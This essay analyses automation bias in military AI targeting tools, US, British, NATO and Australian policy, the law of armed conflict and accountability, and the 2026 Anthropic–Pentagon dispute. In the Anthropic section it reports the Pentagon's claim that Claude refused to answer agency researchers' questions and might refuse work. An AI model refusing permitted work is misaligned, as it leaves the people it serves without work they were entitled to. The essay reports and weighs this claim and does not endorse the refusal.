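*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training, better design and better procedures, based on case studies of Tesla cars, airliners and air defence. The experiments give somewhat more support to training officers in their own jobs than to teaching them about AI in general. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often, and experienced pathology staff relied less on the AI, whereas a background in AI made no clear difference in the West Point results. None of these studies assigned people to training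 at random. An academy could do that fairly easily by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class before the test and the other half afterwards.

Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the label was useless in the experiment because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. A statement of confidence helps officers only if someone has tested the tool in similar conditions. Explanations aren't a dependable substitute. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

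Making the machine easier to correct may be a simpler improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had supposedly suggested. They corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra effort. A targeting screen probably encourages acceptance if an analyst can accept a target with one click but must give a written reason to reject it.

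Trainers could also run drills with seeded errors, like the false targets suggested for Maven's queue. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) sketches such a drill for military operators who detect and respond to hostile activity. Operators who miss obvious errors might then have to follow a checklist. The paper offers a proposal with a hypothetical example, so it doesn't show that drills reduce over-reliance. But drills could give a commander a measured rate of how often operators catch errors, which the cases in this field usually lack.

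The drill needs enough false outputs to be informative. If a reviewer catches six out of 20, the measured rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%. With 60 caught out of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. Reviewers may also look harder when one output in five is false than when one in 20 is, so a drill with too many errors could make them seem better than they are. Whoever runs the drill must be able to withdraw every false output before anyone acts on it.

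## Law, policy and responsibility for AI advice

When an officer accepts wrong advice from a machine and people die, someone has to be held responsible. The best-known American policy in this area is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, but the Pentagon wrote it for weapons, and it may not cover most of the software in a headquarters. The law of armed conflict applies to decisions officers make with that software, but it doesn't prescribe how to check a recommendation, and armed forces have been slow to set their own rules for this.

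### Directive 3000.09 and software that only advises

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 to reduce the risk that a failure in an autonomous weapon would cause an unintended attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it defined such a weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

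Designers must build both types so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. American officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. For an air-defence crew under missile attack, it might mean thinking carefully before switching on the automatic mode.

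The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and it bans no particular weapon. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and also co-wrote the aircraft-identification research, told reporters the new version was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

A tool such as the Maven Smart System recommends targets and passes on orders, but a person approves each attack and a separate weapon carries it out, so on a natural reading the directive does not cover it. The resulting boundary is odd because the same software can fall on either side of it. Software that marks enemy vehicles in a tank gunner's sight is part of a weapon, so the directive applies. If it marks the same vehicles on a screen in a targeting cell, and an officer sends the coordinates to an artillery battery, it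 is arguably just an information system, although a mistake could kill as many people.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software connecting sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. It accepts that this would need a new definition, which supports the view that the current one excludes such software. Supply forecasts, intelligence summaries and draft orders are even further from the directive's subject.

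### American policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang says the order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The clause stops vendors from setting their own limits, but how much checking a staff must do still depends on the law and on the Pentagon's policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

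In April the US military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to choosing targets, but didn't publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the passage on AI initiating actions is about future systems.

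*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version by late November, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

The memorandum also says that commanders remain "responsible and accountable", in reference to obligations on free speech, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. The phrase can be mistaken for a general rule about AI and the use of force, but commanders' responsibility for their attacks comes from older law.

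Congress may add more detail. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Liang reports that the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain what systems need to allow it, including human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records could be especially useful for decision support because investigators could see why the software proposed a target, but only if the final law covers advisory software.

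The committee assigned testing of these systems to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter draft would mainly require the Pentagon to update its directive, leaving more of the detail to the department. Congress had not settled the final act as of October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

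### British, NATO and Australian wording

The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, compares the standards an Australian officer might meet in a coalition:

| Authority | Standard | Document |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09, reissued 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight" | Joint Service Publication 936, November 2024 |
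| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Principles of Responsible Use, 2021, revised 2024 |
| Australia | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls | Defence AI policy, March 2026 |

The British and NATO documents deal with AI in defence generally, so they cover advisory tools more easily than the American directive does. A staff still has to work out what is "appropriate". Twenty seconds per target might be enough for an officer who has studied the site for a week, but far too little for one who has never seen it.

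The Cove website illustrates the problem with an imagined strike. An ally's model recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. Allied officers whom the Australian commander has never met have spent 16 hours building the case. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's, and published Australian doctrine doesn't answer the question. The Cove argues that in practice Australians follow whatever standard the ally has built into the tool, even though they answer to Australian law.

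### The duties behind an attack

All of these armed forces must follow the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Much of the law on attacks is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Suppose a system recommends a building as an enemy command post. The people who plan or approve the attack have three main duties:

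- They must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military objective. A high score from the software may be one piece of evidence, but its value depends on how often such scores have been right in similar places.
- They must take feasible precautions to avoid or reduce civilian harm, such as choosing a smaller weapon or waiting until night.
- They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Software can estimate how many people are inside, but someone still has to judge whether that harm would be excessive.

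Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that these duties assume the attacker can foresee how a tool will perform. An army that hasn't tested a model in dense cities can't know how reliable the model's recommendations will be there. Testing it on data from one war may also reveal little about how it will perform in the next. Human Rights Watch therefore objects to armed forces learning how their systems behave by using them in combat.

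"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew facing an incoming missile doesn't have to take every precaution a planner could take in a week. The standard is harder to apply when an armed force creates the time pressure itself. Project ASGARD, a prototype that the British Army tried out in Estonia in 2025, was meant to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses such a system can't then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

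This seems right for a target that could have waited. It is less clear for a mobile rocket launcher, because acting quickly may protect people, and the law allows commanders to take that into account. A staff would be in a stronger position if it recorded why a target couldn't wait, since the system's speed isn't a military reason to act quickly.

### When a warning is "available"

The law judges commanders on what they could reasonably have known at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, although it convicted him of other crimes. He had expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They didn't, but the tribunal accepted that his fear was honest, given how things looked to him then. When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that commanders have to rely on their assessment of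 the information "reasonably available" to them from all sources.

Rendulic had reports and maps. A modern headquarters has databases that no one could read in a lifetime, and one of them may contain the fact that would have stopped an attack, as reportedly happened before the Minab strike. Whether such a warning was reasonably available probably depends on where it was:

| Where the warning was | Was it reasonably available to the commander? |
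|---|---|
| On the approval screen | Yes |
| One click away, in the target's file | Probably, unless the attack was extremely urgent |
| In another database that the staff could search | Arguable, depending on the time they had and whether a careful staff would have looked |
| In another agency's system that the staff couldn't open | Probably not, although the state itself had the information |

If "available" information meant only what a commander actually saw, a headquarters could reduce its legal risk by showing commanders less. Hardly anyone could lawfully approve an attack if it meant everything on every government computer. A better test would be whether the armed force took reasonable steps to get serious warnings to the person deciding. That test would cover the design of the screen as well as the commander's behaviour.

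More warnings wouldn't necessarily help. If software marks 400 of 1,000 targets as "possibly outdated", officers will soon learn to ignore the mark. A specific note, such as "new entrance and play area since the last review", is much harder to ignore, and an officer can check it against a recent image.

The answer also depends on whether the accused is a commander or a state. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness, so a commander who never received the warning would seldom be guilty of one. A state is responsible for the conduct of its whole armed forces, so it is harder for it to argue that one office didn't know what another had written down. It is still debatable how far a state must go to connect its own files.

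### Who answers for what

A machine's recommendation usually passes through several people before an attack. Each should answer for a different part of the decision, and a record of what they did would show whether they had done it:

| Person | What they answer for | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Keeping a target's file current, or marking it as old | The date and source of the last update |
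| Analyst | Identifying the object | What evidence they examined apart from the machine's output |
| Validator | Checking the analyst's work independently | Which version they checked and what they changed |
| Legal adviser | Advising on whether the attack would be lawful | The facts and doubts they knew about when they gave the advice |
| Approving commander | The decision to attack | What they saw, what they asked and why they approved |

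The table has no row for the person who decides which warnings appear on the commander's screen. This may be an engineer at a software company or an official in a programme office who has no part in any particular attack. An armed force should name someone in uniform to approve that choice. Otherwise, if a warning is left off the screen, each person in the table can truthfully say they never saw it.

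Commanders can rely on competent subordinates, so an old file doesn't automatically make the commander guilty. The Cove bases the commander's responsibility for AI recommendations on the command responsibility rules in Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, which require commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. Software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the duty to verify targets and take precautions is a firmer basis. Command responsibility would matter if, for instance, a commander learned that analysts were approving targets without looking at them and did nothing.

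When responsibility is divided this way, a wrongful strike can result from five small failures, none of them a crime. The state may still owe compensation, and the armed force can retrain or discipline people, but it can do so fairly only if it knows who did what. After the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, an Army board wanted to reprimand a tactical director who hadn't meant to fire.

The Cove suggests five questions to make the legal adviser's part more than a formality. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence the staff holds independently of the AI. Another is what the adviser would want to know with ten more seconds. This question seems particularly useful because the answer may show that the staff has ten more seconds, or ten more minutes.

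### Qualification, certification and incident records

CSET has proposed several ways to prepare people and units before they rely on AI advice. None seems to have become a general requirement in the US military:

| Proposal | How it would work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator qualification | People involved in lethal operations pass an exam suited to their role | The White House ordered an AI training curriculum by 3 October, but no exam |
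| Repeated certification | Units regularly show that they can use the system properly and share performance data with testers | The White House ordered standard methods for testing the systems, not the units |
| Responsible-AI officer | Someone in each unit spreads knowledge, reports mishaps and works to reduce risks | The Pentagon has a small central division for responsible AI |
| Incident records | Units document system flaws and user mistakes, as they already do for accidents | The Senate committee has proposed a central repository |

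The central division is a poor substitute for officers in units. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon had authorised ten posts there in 2023 and filled only three by February 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The department has more than 300 AI projects, or over 100 for each person in the division. The GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the vacancies.

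The GAO also questioned officials from ten projects, some of which identify targets or support tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, a set of six principles from 2021. Three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some of these were at an early stage. But the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because units need monitoring to notice when a model has got worse. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and aren't binding rules.

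Of CSET's four proposals, incident records might be the easiest to introduce, because the services already have procedures for reporting accidents. They would also help with the others, since an exam based on mistakes users have made would be better than one on AI in general. The records should include near misses too. If the software marks a school as a barracks and an analyst rejects it, every other user of the model needs to know about the error.

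### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Pressure on Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" clause led to a lawsuit. The company had loosened Claude's terms for national security customers but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered it removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

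The Pentagon argued that it couldn't depend on a model that might refuse to work. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and a disagreement with Anthropic about whether the company's terms allowed a planned operation. Anthropic said that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the government was punishing the company for its views.

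The courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them, which she read as requiring a hostile motive. She also found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority held that this law requires no bad intent and that the concern about reliability was reasonable. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both opinions).

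In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court hadn't decided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point about reliability, because an officer who builds a plan around a tool needs to know that it will work tomorrow. Anthropic also has a reasonable point about the contract. Directive 3000.09 does not ban any particular weapon, so a promise to stay within the law would permit some weapons that the company thinks are unsafe. But the dispute had little to do with how officers check advice, because Anthropic's ban concerned weapons that act without a person, and in Maven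 a person approves the attack.

Changing vendors can make oversight harder. Officers who have used a model for months know some of its typical mistakes, and that knowledge may not apply to its replacement. The Cove suggests a new legal review whenever an armed force updates, retrains or replaces the model in a decision-support system. Users would also need to learn the new model's weaknesses.

### Is a human approver enough?

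In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, argues that authorisation alone doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement. Villar is responding to Anthropic's position, which could suggest that an AI system is safe enough as long as a person authorises each attack. A civilian, for example, loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and deciding whether that is happening requires knowing what the person is doing and why. A system that matches phone records and movements to a profile removes much of that context and presents the operator with a target it has already identified.

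She distinguishes such systems from tools that only display information and leave people to decide who or what might be a target. She accepts these tools and doesn't call for a ban on AI in war. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, because a map that marks some vehicles in red both displays information and suggests which vehicles might be targets.

Villar goes too far when she calls proper care "unfeasible" for operators who work with machine-made target profiles. An analyst with an hour, a recent image and a second source can recover much of the missing context. The reported 20-second reviews in Gaza support her argument, but they were that short partly because of how much time commanders chose to allow. Her objection is strongest when the operator can see only what the system provides, and an inquiry should give little weight to a signature made in those conditions.

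### The case for new rules, and against them

States discussed military AI in Geneva in June 2026, at informal exchanges that the UN General Assembly called for in resolution 80/58. In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch asked them to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. It wants systems to work at a speed and scale that users can cope with, and it wants governments to disclose how they use AI in attacks. It also says that earlier international declarations rely on vague talk of "responsibility", which can obscure states' existing duties.

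The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It has long held that AI decision support should help people decide, not replace their judgement. In a joint 2020 study, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recommended human supervision of autonomous weapons and limits on their targets and on where and how long they operate. A commander could apply similar limits to an advisory tool, for example by letting it nominate vehicles in open desert as targets but not buildings in a town.

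States disagree about whether they need new law. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in separate UN talks on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia have long resisted a treaty on such weapons and say existing law already applies.

The argument against new rules is stronger for advice than for weapons. The duty to verify a target already applies whether the suggestion comes from a scout, a spreadsheet or a language model. A treaty on decision support would have to define software that changes every few months, and inspectors would struggle to tell a forbidden targeting tool from a permitted mapping program. Law-abiding states might also give up useful tools that other states keep.

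Existing law leaves practical questions open, such as how old a target's file may be before someone must check it again, but armed forces can answer those in their own doctrine without waiting for a treaty. A general moratorium could also do some harm, depending on what counts as the "basis" for a decision. It would stop software from nominating a building as a target, but a broad reading might also stop checks that look for reasons to reject a target, like the one Palantir added to Maven after Minab.
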